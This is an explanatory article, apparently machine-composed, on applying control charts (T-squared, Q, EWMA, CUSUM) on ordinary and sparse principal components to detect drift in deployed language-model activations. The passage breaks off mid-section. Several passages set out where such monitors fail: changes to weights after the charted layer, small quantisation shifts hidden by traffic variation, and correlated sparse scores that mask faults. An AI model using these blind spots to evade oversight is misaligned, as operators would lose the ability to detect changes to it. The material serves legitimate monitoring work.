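# Control charts on sparse principal components for detecting drift in language model activations

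## Control charts, principal components and model activations

Statistical process control is a set of methods for detecting when a process that always varies a little has started to vary for a new reason. Its main tool is the control chart, a plot of measurements over time with limits marking the normal range. Chemical plants chart hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flow rates together by compressing the correlated readings into a few weighted sums, called principal components. A large language model also produces thousands of correlated numbers, called activations, at every step. Engineers could chart these in the same way to detect when a deployed model has begun to run differently. Sparse principal components, which each use only a few of the activations, should make an alarm easier to trace to its source.

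### A chart of one variable

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched a modern control chart in a memorandum in May 1924, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of NIST's statistics handbook. Shewhart distinguished common causes of variation, which are a permanent part of the process, from assignable causes, which disturb it occasionally and can be found and removed.

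A textbook chapter, *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, uses a school bus to show the difference between ordinary variation and variation with a specific cause. Patrick Nolan, aged eleven, noted on 26 mornings how many minutes after eight his bus arrived. The mean was 18.89 minutes, and the standard deviation, estimated from the differences between consecutive mornings, was 2.82 minutes. The control limits customarily lie three standard deviations either side of the mean, here at 10.44 and 27.35 minutes. Two mornings fell above the upper limit, at 27.5 and 28 minutes. Patrick had noted that the door opener broke on one and that there was a new driver on the other. Ordinary traffic and slow boarding account for the rest of the variation.

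The method of estimating the spread matters here. The two late buses inflate the ordinary standard deviation of all 26 times to about 3.36 minutes. An upper limit based on that figure would be 28.97 minutes, so neither late bus would have set off an alarm.

The 26 mornings are the reference sample, which is treated as normal and used to set the limits. In this stage, called Phase I, statisticians look for points outside the limits, drop those whose cause they can find and prevent, and recompute the limits, often several times. They then freeze the limits for Phase II, the monitoring phase, and compare each new observation with them. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) gives the usual guideline for setting up a chart as 100 to 125 observations, so Patrick's chart, with 26, is a rough one.

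Even when nothing is wrong, some observations will exceed any limit by chance, and their share is the false alarm rate. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* calculates that, for normally distributed data, three-sigma limits leave a probability of 0.00135 on each side, or 0.0027 in total. It describes the choice of rate as arbitrary, since it depends on how much risk of searching for a problem that doesn't exist the managers will accept. The average run length is the mean number of observations until an alarm, and while nothing is wrong it equals one divided by the false alarm rate. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* gives the standard example of 1/0.0027, or about 370 observations. A chart with a single upper limit and a false alarm rate of 0.001 produces, on average, one false alarm per 1,000 independent observations.

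The average run length also measures how long a chart takes to detect a change. Suppose the bus route changes and every arrival is one standard deviation later. The chance that a morning falls outside the limits rises only to about 0.023, so the chart takes about 44 mornings, on average, to raise an alarm. Chang and Ghafariasl say that charts that pool evidence over many observations are better suited to shifts this small.

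Even a low false alarm rate can produce enough false alarms to be a nuisance when there are many measurements. Bzik (2024), a statistician writing for the standards body ASTM, gives the example of a machine that records a measurement every four minutes, or 360 a day. With three-sigma limits, its chart would give nearly one false alarm a day even if the machine were working properly. A language model service that charts a million tokens (words or pieces of words) a day with a false alarm rate of 0.001 would get about a thousand false alarms a day.

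A control chart that raises no alarms indicates only that the process is "in control", which NIST describes as statistically predictable. The process's average level may still be unacceptable. A model that already gave bad answers when engineers collected the reference sample can keep giving them without triggering an alarm.

### Several variables at once

Giving each variable its own control chart produces too many false alarms when there are many variables. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives the chance of at least one false alarm on a given observation as 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^*p*, for *p* independent variables whose charts each have a false alarm rate of 0.0027. That chance is about 10% for 40 variables and nearly 100% for 4,096, with an average of about eleven false alarms per observation in the latter case. Wider limits fix this, but when the variables are correlated,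 separate charts with wide limits miss real changes.

MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, give an example in which separate control charts miss a bad lot. Two quality measurements of a product have a correlation of −0.94, so when one is high, the other is almost always low. Every lot is within the limits on both charts, including one that a customer complained about. On a plot of one measurement against the other, the normal lots form a long, thin ellipse, and the bad lot is clearly outside it because its combination of values is unusual.

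Principal components turn this picture into numbers. A component is a weighted sum of the variables:

*t* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*_q*x*_q

The weights *p* are the loadings, and the value *t* for one observation is its score. The first component has the loadings that give the scores the largest possible variance. The squares of the loadings must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would raise the variance. NIST's *Principal Components* includes this condition to fix a unique solution. Each later component has the largest remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

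Take two variables with MacGregor and Kourti's correlation of −0.94, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Component 1 has loadings 0.71 and −0.71 and a variance of 1.94, which is 97% of the total. Component 2 has loadings 0.71 and 0.71 and a variance of only 0.06. Now consider two invented lots:

| | First variable | Second variable | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
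|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot A | 2 | −2 | 2.83 (2.0 standard deviations) | 0 |
| Lot B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.83 (11.5 standard deviations) |

The two lots look equally harmless on separate charts because all four values are two standard deviations from the mean. Lot A follows the usual pattern of one high value and one low, but lot B breaks it, and its score on component 2 is far beyond any sensible limit. *Multivariate Control Charts* gives a less extreme example, with 20 samples of two measurements that normally rise and fall together. The joint chart flags two of the samples, and the separate charts flag none.

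With hundreds of variables, engineers usually keep only the first few components, which can hide an unusual observation. Lot B, for example, would score zero and look average if component 1 were the only one kept. Engineers therefore chart two numbers: Hotelling's T-squared, which measures how far the retained scores are from their reference mean, and Q, which measures the part of the observation that the retained components do not reproduce.

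MacGregor and Kourti argue that the compression works in factories because only a few underlying events drive a plant at any time, and its many sensors all reflect those same events. But an ordinary component mixes all the variables, so a high score does not point to any one of them. As NIST puts it, "The identity of the original variables is lost!" Sparse loadings, most of which are exactly zero, are meant to recover that identity.

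### The activations of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text token by token through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer combines this vector with information from earlier tokens, computes a result and adds that result to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

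An activation vector is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Each entry, or coordinate, is analogous to one sensor in a factory. Engineers can read the vector from the residual stream between layers, or from the neurons inside a layer, whose values the layer uses to compute what it adds to the residual stream. Reading the vector requires access to the running model, so a customer who sees only the model's text output cannot do it.

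Activation vectors are long even in a small model such as Llama 3 8B, which Meta released with open weights in 2024. It has 32 layers, 4,096 coordinates in its residual stream and 14,336 neurons in each layer. Recording every layer would yield 131,072 residual-stream values per token, though a chart would normally use one layer or a few. Even for one layer, the guideline of 100 to 125 observations is too low, because the covariance matrix of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. Chang and Ghafariasl identify this as the standing difficulty with multivariate charts and list principal components among the remedies. Language models do produce data faster than factories, since a busy service generates millions of tokens a day.

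Those tokens are not independent, however. A 500-token answer gives 500 vectors at each layer, but they are all computed from overlapping text, so they carry much less information than 500 vectors from 500 different users. Traffic also varies with office hours, languages and popular tasks. Whoever sets up the chart has to decide whether one observation is a token, the average over a conversation or the average over an hour, and the average run length is measured in that unit.

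Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, starts from this dependence. Users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts, so Xie models the interactions as one dependent process and treats the monitoring of deployed models as a process control problem. The proposed charts track observable scores, such as refusal behaviour or calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy). Internal representations are only an optional refinement, because they differ from model to model and outsiders often cannot access them. This objection is fair for an auditor or a customer, but weaker for the company that runs the model.

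### Changed inputs or a changed model

"Drift" here can mean a change in the model or a change in its inputs. If the weights and settings stay fixed, an activation vector depends only on the tokens up to that point, apart from small rounding differences. A change in the distribution of activations then reflects a change in the inputs, for example because students go on holiday or a new customer sends only legal contracts in Portuguese.

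Alternatively, somebody may have changed the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the usual ways: fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits), distillation (training one model to imitate another), more reinforcement learning, and a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which precede the user's text). All of these can alter the activations on the same user input. The system prompt is strictly speaking an input, but the operator controls it and it affects every conversation, so it makes sense to count a new one as a change to the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt went live in the version of Grok on the platform X.

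Some changes to a model shift its internal representations only slightly. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compared the representations of 23 base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions, and also measured the effect of quantisation. On its own index of geometric change, storing weights in 8 bits produced a drift of 0.74% with negligible loss of accuracy, and storing them in 4 bits produced 3.6%. Daily variation in traffic could easily hide a shift of that size.

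A chart of live traffic cannot distinguish changed inputs from a changed model, because both affect the same charted values. Engineers can tell them apart by replaying a fixed set of prompts. When they collect the reference sample, they also store some complete token sequences, including the answers, and record the activation vectors these produce. Later they feed the same tokens through the deployed system and subtract the old vectors from the new ones. If the differences are no larger than rounding error, the model has not changed on those prompts, and an alarm on live traffic suggests that the inputs changed. If the differences are larger, the model has changed, but the traffic may have changed too. To check, engineers can run stored traffic from the reference period through the new model and compare the activations with those from current traffic.

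Fixing the whole sequence matters because, if the model wrote fresh answers each time, random sampling would produce different tokens, and so different activations, even if the model had not changed. The replay also has to pass through the full deployed system, since testing the weights alone would miss a new system prompt.

Subtraction greatly increases sensitivity because it removes the variation between inputs. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across traffic and an update moves it by 0.05. On live traffic, that shift equals three standard errors of the average only after about 3,600 independent observations. On replay, where rounding error is around 0.001, one token is enough to detect the shift.

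The closest published test used model outputs instead of activations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compared the log probabilities that a model assigns to candidate next tokens, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. One-token prompts worked almost as well as longer ones. A model computes these probabilities from its last activation vector, so an engineer with access to the activations should be able to detect changes at least as well, unless the change is only in the final conversion from vector to probabilities.

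Replay covers only the conditions that the stored prompts exercise, so a replay set needs examples of every mode in which the model runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a behavioural test that compares a model's answers before and after a change. In that test, a few hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer hid most of the drift caused by harmful training. Activations might have revealed this drift, but that is not a safe assumption. Replay also cannot replace the live chart, because fixed prompts contain no information about what users have started to ask.

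### What an alarm has to provide

Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation*, repeat four conditions that the statistician J. E. Jackson set for any multivariate control procedure. The procedure must show whether the process is in control, have a specified overall probability of a false alarm, and take account of the relationships among the variables. When the process is out of control, it must also identify the problem, which Bersimis and colleagues consider the hardest condition to meet.

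Principal components account for the relationships among variables. For activations, the false alarm probability and the diagnosis are much less settled, and experience with other monitors is little help. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present an approach or tool for monitoring machine learning systems in use. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 offered no formal evaluation. Studies of control charts on a model's activations therefore need to establish whether engineers can trust an alarm and whether they can tell from it what moved.

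## The case for T-squared and residual charts on component scores

Charting T-squared and Q on principal components comes mostly from chemometrics, the use of statistics on chemical measurements. T-squared came first, but it fails when there are many variables, so chemometricians combined it with principal components.

### T-squared on the raw variables

Harold Hotelling brought multivariate methods into quality control in 1947 with a study of bombsights, according to Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*. With one variable, a natural measure of how unusual an observation is would be its squared distance from the mean in standard deviations, (*x* − *x̄*)²/*s*². Hotelling's T-squared extends this to *d* variables:

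*T*² = (**x** − **x̄**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x** − **x̄**)

Here **x** is the new observation, **x̄** is the mean of the reference sample and **S** is its covariance matrix. Multiplying by the inverse of **S** serves the same purpose as dividing by *s*². It gives less weight to deviations in directions where the variables normally vary a lot and more weight where they hardly vary. The two invented lots from the previous section looked equally harmless when their measurements were considered separately, but their T-squared values are 4.1 (lot A) and 133 (lot B).

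If the data are normal and engineers know the true mean and covariance, T-squared follows a chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of *d* independent standard normal variables. For two variables and a false alarm rate of 0.0027, the limit is 11.8, so lot B sets off an alarm and lot A doesn't.

The inverse of **S** exists only if the reference sample varies in every direction. After we subtract their mean, *n* observations can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions. Suppose engineers spend 30 days collecting hourly averages from a layer with 4,096 coordinates. Their 720 vectors vary in at most 719 directions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,377 others, and computing T-squared would require dividing by zero.

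More data removes the zeros but leaves a milder form of the problem. SAS's statistical software manual *The MVPMODEL Procedure* notes that high correlation makes the matrix nearly singular, meaning that it has almost no variance in some directions. Dividing by those tiny variances magnifies noise. Estimation error also inflates T-squared. If the engineers estimated the covariance from 5,000 independent, normally distributed vectors of 4,096 coordinates, T-squared for ordinary new observations would average about 22,700, compared with 4,096 if they knew the true covariance. A correctly calculated limit allows for the inflation, but the chart is then much less sensitive.

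### Splitting each observation in two

The way out is to rewrite T-squared in terms of principal components. SAS shows that it equals the sum of the squared scores, each divided by the variance of its component:

*T*² = *t*₁²/λ₁ + *t*₂²/λ₂ + … + *t*_d²/λ_d

The trouble comes from the last terms, where λ is tiny or zero. Chemometricians therefore keep only the first *k* terms and call the shorter sum T-squared:

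*T*² = *t*₁²/λ₁ + … + *t*_k²/λ_k

They then rebuild the observation from its *k* scores, by multiplying each score by its component's loadings and adding the results to the mean. Q is the squared length of the difference between the observation **x** and this reconstruction **x̂**:

*Q* = (*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*x*_d − *x̂*_d)²

Q also equals the sum of the squared scores on all the dropped components, without dividing by their variances, so it can still be computed when a dropped direction has zero variance in the reference sample. However, Q gives every dropped direction the same weight, so a shift in a direction that normally barely varies counts no more than an equal shift in a noisy one. Many authors call Q the squared prediction error, or SPE, although it involves no forecasting.

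Engineers have to choose *k*, the number of components to keep. In *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart*, Capezza, Centofanti and colleagues (2024) give the usual rule, which is to keep enough components to explain 70 to 90% of the total variance. They standardise the variables first so that those with the largest spread don't dominate the components.

A small example shows what T-squared and the residual each measure. Four coordinates have means of zero, and we keep one component with loadings (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and a score variance of 4. The component's score is high when all four coordinates are high together. If the first coordinate shifts by 2 while the others stay at zero, the observation is (2, 0, 0, 0).

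- The score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.
- T-squared is 1²/4 = 0.25.
- The reconstruction is 1 × (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which leaves a residual of (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5).
- Q is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3.

The observation's squared length is 4, of which the component accounts for 1 and the residual for 3.

Whether a Q of 3 is large depends on how much the coordinates normally vary outside the component. Suppose each of the three dropped components has variance 0.1. Each coordinate then has a standard deviation of about 1.04 and a correlation of 0.91 with each of the others. A shift of 2 is less than two standard deviations, so a separate chart of the first coordinate would give no alarm. The table compares this observation with two others, with limits that give each chart a false alarm rate of 0.001.

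| Observation | T-squared (limit 10.9) | Q (limit 1.7) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 3 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| (4, 4, 4, 4) | 16 | 0 |

T-squared is high when an observation contains an unusual amount of a familiar pattern, as (4, 4, 4, 4) does, and Q is high when the observation doesn't fit the pattern. If a user pastes in an enormous file of code, a component that already varies with code might go far beyond its normal range, which would raise T-squared. Fine-tuning that made coordinates move together in a new way would raise Q. But fine-tuning could also shift the activations along an existing component, so engineers can't tell the type of cause from which chart gave the alarm.

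Both charts miss some changes. If the reference sample contained Portuguese conversations and their share of traffic doubles from 5% to 10%, each activation vector still looks normal by itself. A chart with only an upper limit also misses unusually low values, which would result if a fault made the activations nearly the same for every input. Bersimis and colleagues use only an upper limit for T-squared because small values belong to observations close to the mean. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* describes charts that also have a lower limit, which seem better for activations.

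### Where the limits come from

The chi-squared limit assumes that the mean and variances are known exactly. When engineers estimate them from *n* reference observations, the limit for a new observation has to be wider:

*T*² limit = [*k*(*n* + 1)(*n* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − *k*))] × *F*

*F* is the value that an F distribution with *k* and *n* − *k* degrees of freedom exceeds with probability equal to the false alarm rate. For one component and a rate of 0.001, the limit is 13.8 with 30 reference observations. With 1,000 observations it is 10.9, close to the chi-squared value of 10.8. The formula requires *n* to be larger than *k*, which is easy to arrange with 20 components but was impossible with 720 vectors and 4,096 raw coordinates.

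This limit applies only in the monitoring phase. The reference observations helped determine the mean and covariance, so they lie closer to that mean than new data would and need a different limit, based on a beta distribution. SAS uses the beta limit by default, so engineers who use it to monitor live data need to change the setting.

Q is harder to handle because it is a sum of squared normal variables with unequal variances, and such a sum has no simple distribution. J. E. Jackson and Govind Mudholkar published the standard approximation in 1979. They raised Q to a power *h* that makes its distribution roughly normal, took an ordinary normal limit and converted it back:

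*Q* limit = θ₁ [1 + *zh*√(2θ₂)/θ₁ + θ₂*h*(*h* − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/*h*), with *h* = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²)

Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the sums of the dropped components' variances, squared variances and cubed variances. The standard normal quantile for the chosen false alarm rate is *z*, which is 3.09 when that rate is 0.001. In the four-coordinate example, θ₁ is 0.3, θ₂ is 0.03 and θ₃ is 0.003, so *h* is 1/3 and the formula gives a limit of 1.66. The exact limit is 1.63.

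An older approximation by George Box treats Q as a chi-squared variable scaled to match Q's mean and variance. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) recommends Box's limit because it agrees with Jackson and Mudholkar's only in uncommon cases, but their disagreement doesn't show which is more accurate. Both can be far off when the dropped components have uneven variances, even if the data are perfectly normal. If one dropped component has a variance of 1 and ten others have 0.1 each, the correct limit for a false alarm rate of 0.001 is about 11.9. Box's approximation gives 9.7, which roughly triples the false alarms, and Jackson and Mudholkar's gives 18.9, which would hide many real changes.

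Engineers with plenty of data can avoid the formulas. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025), which charts whole curves instead of single readings, splits the reference sample in two. One part determines the components, and the other sets the limits at the values of T-squared and Q that the chosen share of its observations exceed. Components fit the observations that produced them better than they fit new ones, so Q would be too low if both steps used the same data. For a false alarm rate of 0.001, only about three of 3,000 observations in the second part would exceed the limit, which makes the limit very uncertain. With 100,000 observations, about a hundred would. A busy language model service could easily collect that many, so measured limits are a better default for activations than either formula.

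*Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) treats an observation as possibly faulty if either the T-squared or the residual statistic exceeds its limit, so a false-alarm rate of 0.001 on each chart gives a combined rate of about 0.002. Capezza and colleagues correct for this by setting each chart's rate to 1 − √(1 − α), where α is the desired overall rate. An overall rate of 0.001 then requires about 0.0005 on each chart.

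### What the limits assume

Calculating components, T-squared and Q does not require normal data, but the F limit for T-squared and both formulas for the Q limit do. Capezza and colleagues justify assuming normal scores with the central limit theorem, since a score is a sum of many variables and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. This argument is weaker when a few coordinates with extreme values dominate the sum, as can happen with activations. Limits measured from the data don't require normality, but they need enough data in the tail.

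The formulas also assume that observations are independent, but consecutive tokens are not. Measured limits only partly avoid this problem. They can give the intended false alarm rate over the long run, but the alarms may arrive in clusters, and the limits are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent observations.

Finally, the reference sample has to represent normal operation, because no formula can correct for one that doesn't. Capezza and colleagues simulated reference samples of 4,000 observations in which outliers occurred with a probability of 5%. The outliers widened the limits, and ordinary T-squared and Q charts detected fewer real shifts as the outliers became more severe. Deleting the observations that exceed the limits and recalculating, as is usual in Phase I, hardly helped when the outliers affected individual variables independently. A method that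 replaced the suspect values and used robust estimates of the components kept almost all of its detection power.

Independent faults in single variables are a bigger problem for longer vectors. If each variable has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 60% of observations with ten variables are clean, but practically none are with 4,096 variables. Deleting every affected observation would then leave almost no reference sample.

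### Small shifts that persist

T-squared and Q use only the current observation, so they are slow to detect a small shift that persists. One remedy is the multivariate exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, introduced. Applied to component scores, it starts from **z**₀ = 0 and updates a running average after each observation:

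**z**_i = *r***t**_i + (1 − *r*)**z**_(i−1)

The vector **t**_i holds the *k* scores of observation *i*, and *r* is a number between 0 and 1. With *r* = 0.1, the latest observation has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. Averaging reduces the variance of each score to *r*/(2 − *r*) of its original value once the chart has run for a while, so the charted number is

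*T*² = [(2 − *r*)/*r*] × (*z*₁²/λ₁ + … + *z*_k²/λ_k)

With *r* = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.23 times that of the score, so a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the score eventually becomes a shift of about 4.4 standard deviations in the average. No simple distribution gives the limit, so statisticians find it by simulation.

*Multivariate Control Charts* reproduces the run lengths that Lowry and colleagues calculated. They set both charts to give one false alarm every 200 observations on average and measured each shift in standard deviations, allowing for correlation.

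| Variables | Size of shift | Observations to alarm, T-squared | Observations to alarm, EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 42 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 117 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 9.1 | 5.2 |

T-squared detects a large shift in two variables slightly faster. With 20 variables it becomes much slower, because the sum includes the noise of all 20 even if only one has shifted. This is another reason to chart a few components, provided that the shift lies within them.

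How much the delay matters depends on what counts as one observation. If each observation is one token, 20 and 117 observations both pass in moments. If each is an hourly average, the EWMA chart takes 20 hours and the T-squared chart almost five days. These run lengths assume independent observations, so they would not apply directly to a stream of tokens.

A multivariate cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart also accumulates evidence, but without down-weighting older observations at a fixed rate. Ronald Crosier's version, as described by Bersimis and colleagues, keeps a running vector total of deviations from the mean. After adding each new deviation, it shortens the vector by a fixed amount *k* (here an allowance, not the number of components), or resets it to zero if it is shorter than *k*. Random deviations mostly cancel or disappear in the resets, while a persistent shift accumulates in one direction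 until the vector's length exceeds the limit. Crosier recommended setting *k* to half the size of the shift engineers want to detect.

Both methods accumulate vectors and square them only at the end. This order matters because squaring removes the direction of a deviation, so random deviations in opposite directions can no longer cancel. Bersimis and colleagues report that ordinary CUSUMs of successive T-squared values, which add up distances that are already squared, perform poorly.

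The same reasoning applies to Q. In the four-coordinate example, suppose the first coordinate shifts permanently by 0.5 instead of 2. The shift adds only 0.19 to Q, well below the limit of 1.66, so single observations will rarely raise an alarm. If engineers average the residual vectors of 50 independent observations before squaring, the shift still contributes 0.19, but the limit falls to 1.66/50, or about 0.03, which makes the shift obvious. Averaging would also reveal the extra Portuguese conversations, because a change in the mix of traffic moves the mean.

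Accumulating charts have a weakness called inertia. If the running average is on one side of the mean when a shift occurs in the opposite direction, the new observations first have to cancel the old ones. Lowry and colleagues found that the EWMA and CUSUM charts detected shifts about equally quickly, and advise always running an ordinary Hotelling chart alongside either one.

### A test on a simulated chemical plant

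In *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2025) tested the ordinary charts on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a standard benchmark. The simulation records 52 variables every three minutes. In each test run, the plant operated normally for eight hours before a fault began.

Their model kept four components. The first two explained only about 20% of the variance, so this plant did not match the assumption that a few underlying events drive all the sensors. Even so, both the T-squared and the Q chart detected a sudden change in the ratio of two ingredients, A and C. The authors say the Q chart is usually the first to signal when a process goes out of control.

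Both charts missed a sudden change in the temperature of another ingredient, D. Duma and colleagues scored the charts by averaging the share of normal observations below the limit and the share of faulty observations above it. For this fault, the score stayed at 0.5 for any number of components, the same as for a chart that never gives an alarm. None of the 52 variables measures the temperature of D directly, so the fault was visible only through its weak effects elsewhere in the plant.

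The authors then tried kernel methods, which replace the straight-line relationships of ordinary components with curved ones. With a single kernel setting for all variables, the method also missed the temperature fault. With a separate setting for each variable, it detected the fault, but the authors had to tune these settings on examples of faulty operation, whereas ordinary charts need only normal data. The tuned model also detected two faults that were not in its training data, but both closely resembled the training faults, and one was a random variation in the same temperature.

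Engineers monitoring a language model would rarely have examples of the drift they are worried about, so the kernel result is of limited use to them. They can learn more from the missed fault. A transformer has no exact equivalent of the unmeasured temperature if engineers record a layer's full activation vector for every token, because the later layers' output depends only on those vectors and the layers' own weights. But someone could change those weights, and the recorded vectors for the same text would stay the same. A chart placed halfway through the model would not detect the change, however well its limits were set, until the altered answers became part of the model's input later in the conversation.

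## The case for sparse loadings

When an ordinary principal component's score raises an alarm, an engineer has to look at the component's loadings to find out what moved. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, practically all the loadings are non-zero. If they are of similar size, each is about 1/64, and the 20 largest make up only about 0.5% of the component's squared length, so nobody can interpret the component by reading its loadings.

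A component with only 20 non-zero loadings is short enough to read in full. The engineer can plot those 20 coordinates over the days before the alarm and look up the tokens on which they were highest, although the coordinates may not be the right 20.

One way to get sparse loadings is to compute ordinary principal components and set the small loadings to zero. Nabhan, Mei and Shi (2019), in *High Dimensional Process Monitoring Using Robust Sparse Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, list this "simple thresholding" among the earliest methods. It works badly when thousands of small loadings matter jointly. In the example above, it would discard 99.5% of the component. Later methods choose the support (the set of coordinates with non-zero loadings) and the loading values together, so that a short list of coordinates captures as much variance as possible.

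### Two ways to compute sparse components

Hui Zou, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani published the best-known method in 2006. Ordinary components solve a reconstruction problem: compress each observation to *k* scores, then rebuild it with the smallest possible squared error. Zou and colleagues turned this into a regression and added a charge for non-zero entries. Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2019), in *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful. Part I*, restate the problem, which is to find two matrices **A** and **B**, each with one row per coordinate and one column per component, that minimise

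Σ_i ‖**x**_i − **AB**ᵀ**x**_i‖² + λ Σ_j ‖**b**_j‖² + Σ_j γ_j ‖**b**_j‖₁, subject to **A**ᵀ**A** = **I**

Here **x**_i is observation *i*, measured from the mean, and **b**_j is column *j* of **B**. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps the solution stable when coordinates are highly correlated or outnumber the observations. The third, the L1 penalty, sums the absolute values of the entries in each column and produces the zeros. It increases at the same rate with an entry's size however small the entry is, so an entry that contributes too little to the reconstruction becomes exactly zero. A squared penalty is negligible near zero, so it leaves small entries nonzero.

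The algorithm alternates between updating **B** and updating **A** until both stop changing. With **A** fixed, it finds each column of **B** with a penalised regression that predicts one component's scores from the coordinates. It then holds **B** fixed and finds the best **A** with a standard matrix decomposition. If every γ is zero, the columns of **B**, rescaled to length 1, are the ordinary loadings.

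Daniela Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie took a different route in 2009 with the penalised matrix decomposition. It finds one component at a time. If **X** is the table of data, with one row per observation, the problem is to maximise

**u**ᵀ**Xp**, subject to ‖**p**‖₁ ≤ *c*, ‖**p**‖² ≤ 1 and ‖**u**‖² ≤ 1

The vector **p** holds the loadings, and **u** holds one number per observation, proportional to its score. Without the limit *c*, the solution is the first ordinary component. The absolute values of equal loadings add up to 64 across all 4,096 coordinates but only about 4.5 across 20, so a *c* of about 4.5 rules out most vectors with many nonzero loadings.

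This algorithm also alternates between two steps. With **u** fixed, it computes **X**ᵀ**u**, which has one entry per coordinate, moves every entry towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, and rescales the result to length 1. For example, if the amount is 0.3, the entries (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1) become (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), then (0.83, 0.55, 0, 0) after rescaling. With **p** fixed, the best **u** is **Xp**, also rescaled. To find the next component, the algorithm subtracts the first component's reconstruction from the data and starts again on the remainder, a step called deflation.

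Both methods leave the engineer to decide how many loadings stay non-zero. Gajjar, Kulahci and Palazoglu (2016) describe three procedures for choosing this number for each component in *Process Knowledge Discovery and Selecting Number of Non-Zero Loadings*. The first tries every combination of numbers across the components, which soon becomes impossible because 14 components of 33 variables allow 33¹⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10²¹. The second starts with very sparse components and searches forwards, with a minimum set for the total variance captured. The third varies the number for one component while holding everything else constant.

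In *Sparse Principal Component Analysis (SPCA) to Facilitate Knowledge Discovery and Process Monitoring*, Palazoglu and Kulahci start their forward search from a pair of variables, because the smallest relationship to expect in a chemical plant is between a valve or other setting and the variable it controls. The search then adds loadings, one component at a time, until the variance explained stops improving. A transformer has no control loops to suggest a starting point, so its engineers might instead begin with the number of coordinates someone could realistically inspect after an alarm.

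### Weights, loadings and what sparsity gives up

In ordinary principal components, the same numbers serve as both weights and loadings in the strict sense. Weights determine how much each coordinate counts towards a score, and loadings determine how much each coordinate changes in the reconstruction when the score rises by one. Sparse methods use separate numbers for the two roles. In the problem that Zou and colleagues posed, **B** holds the weights and is sparse, while **A** is used to reconstruct the observation and usually isn't sparse. In Witten and colleagues' problem, the sparse vector **p** is used to reconstruct the observation. Authors commonly call both **B** and **p** "sparse loadings", so the phrase can mean different things in different software.

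Ordinary loadings are also orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and their scores are uncorrelated. Within a given set of directions, normally only one choice of components has both properties, and it is rarely sparse. In the four-coordinate example from the previous section, where the coordinates rise and fall together, the single ordinary component, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has a variance of 4 and captures 93% of the total. If we allow only two non-zero loadings, the component (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) has a variance of 2.05 and captures 48%. Adding (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) raises this to 95%, so we need two readable components to replace the ordinary one.

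These two components share no coordinates, so they are orthogonal. But their scores have a correlation of 0.95, because all four coordinates still move together. Using the usual T-squared formula would mean treating the scores as uncorrelated.

That mistake can hide a large fault. Suppose the first two coordinates rise by 2 and the other two fall by 2, giving (2, 2, −2, −2). The ordinary one-component charts detect this, with a Q of 16 against a limit of 1.7. The two sparse components reproduce the observation exactly, so their Q is zero. The usual formula gives a T-squared of 7.8, below the limit of 13.8 for two components and a false alarm rate of 0.001, so neither chart raises an alarm. Using the full covariance matrix of the scores, which includes their correlation, gives a T-squared of 160.

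### Correcting the scores and residuals

A second error arises when supports overlap. *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part II* (Camacho, Smilde and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three variables and two independent sources of variation, *a* and *b*. The first variable equals *a*, the second *a* + *b*, and the third *b*. Two sparse components with loadings (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71) describe these data perfectly but share the second variable.

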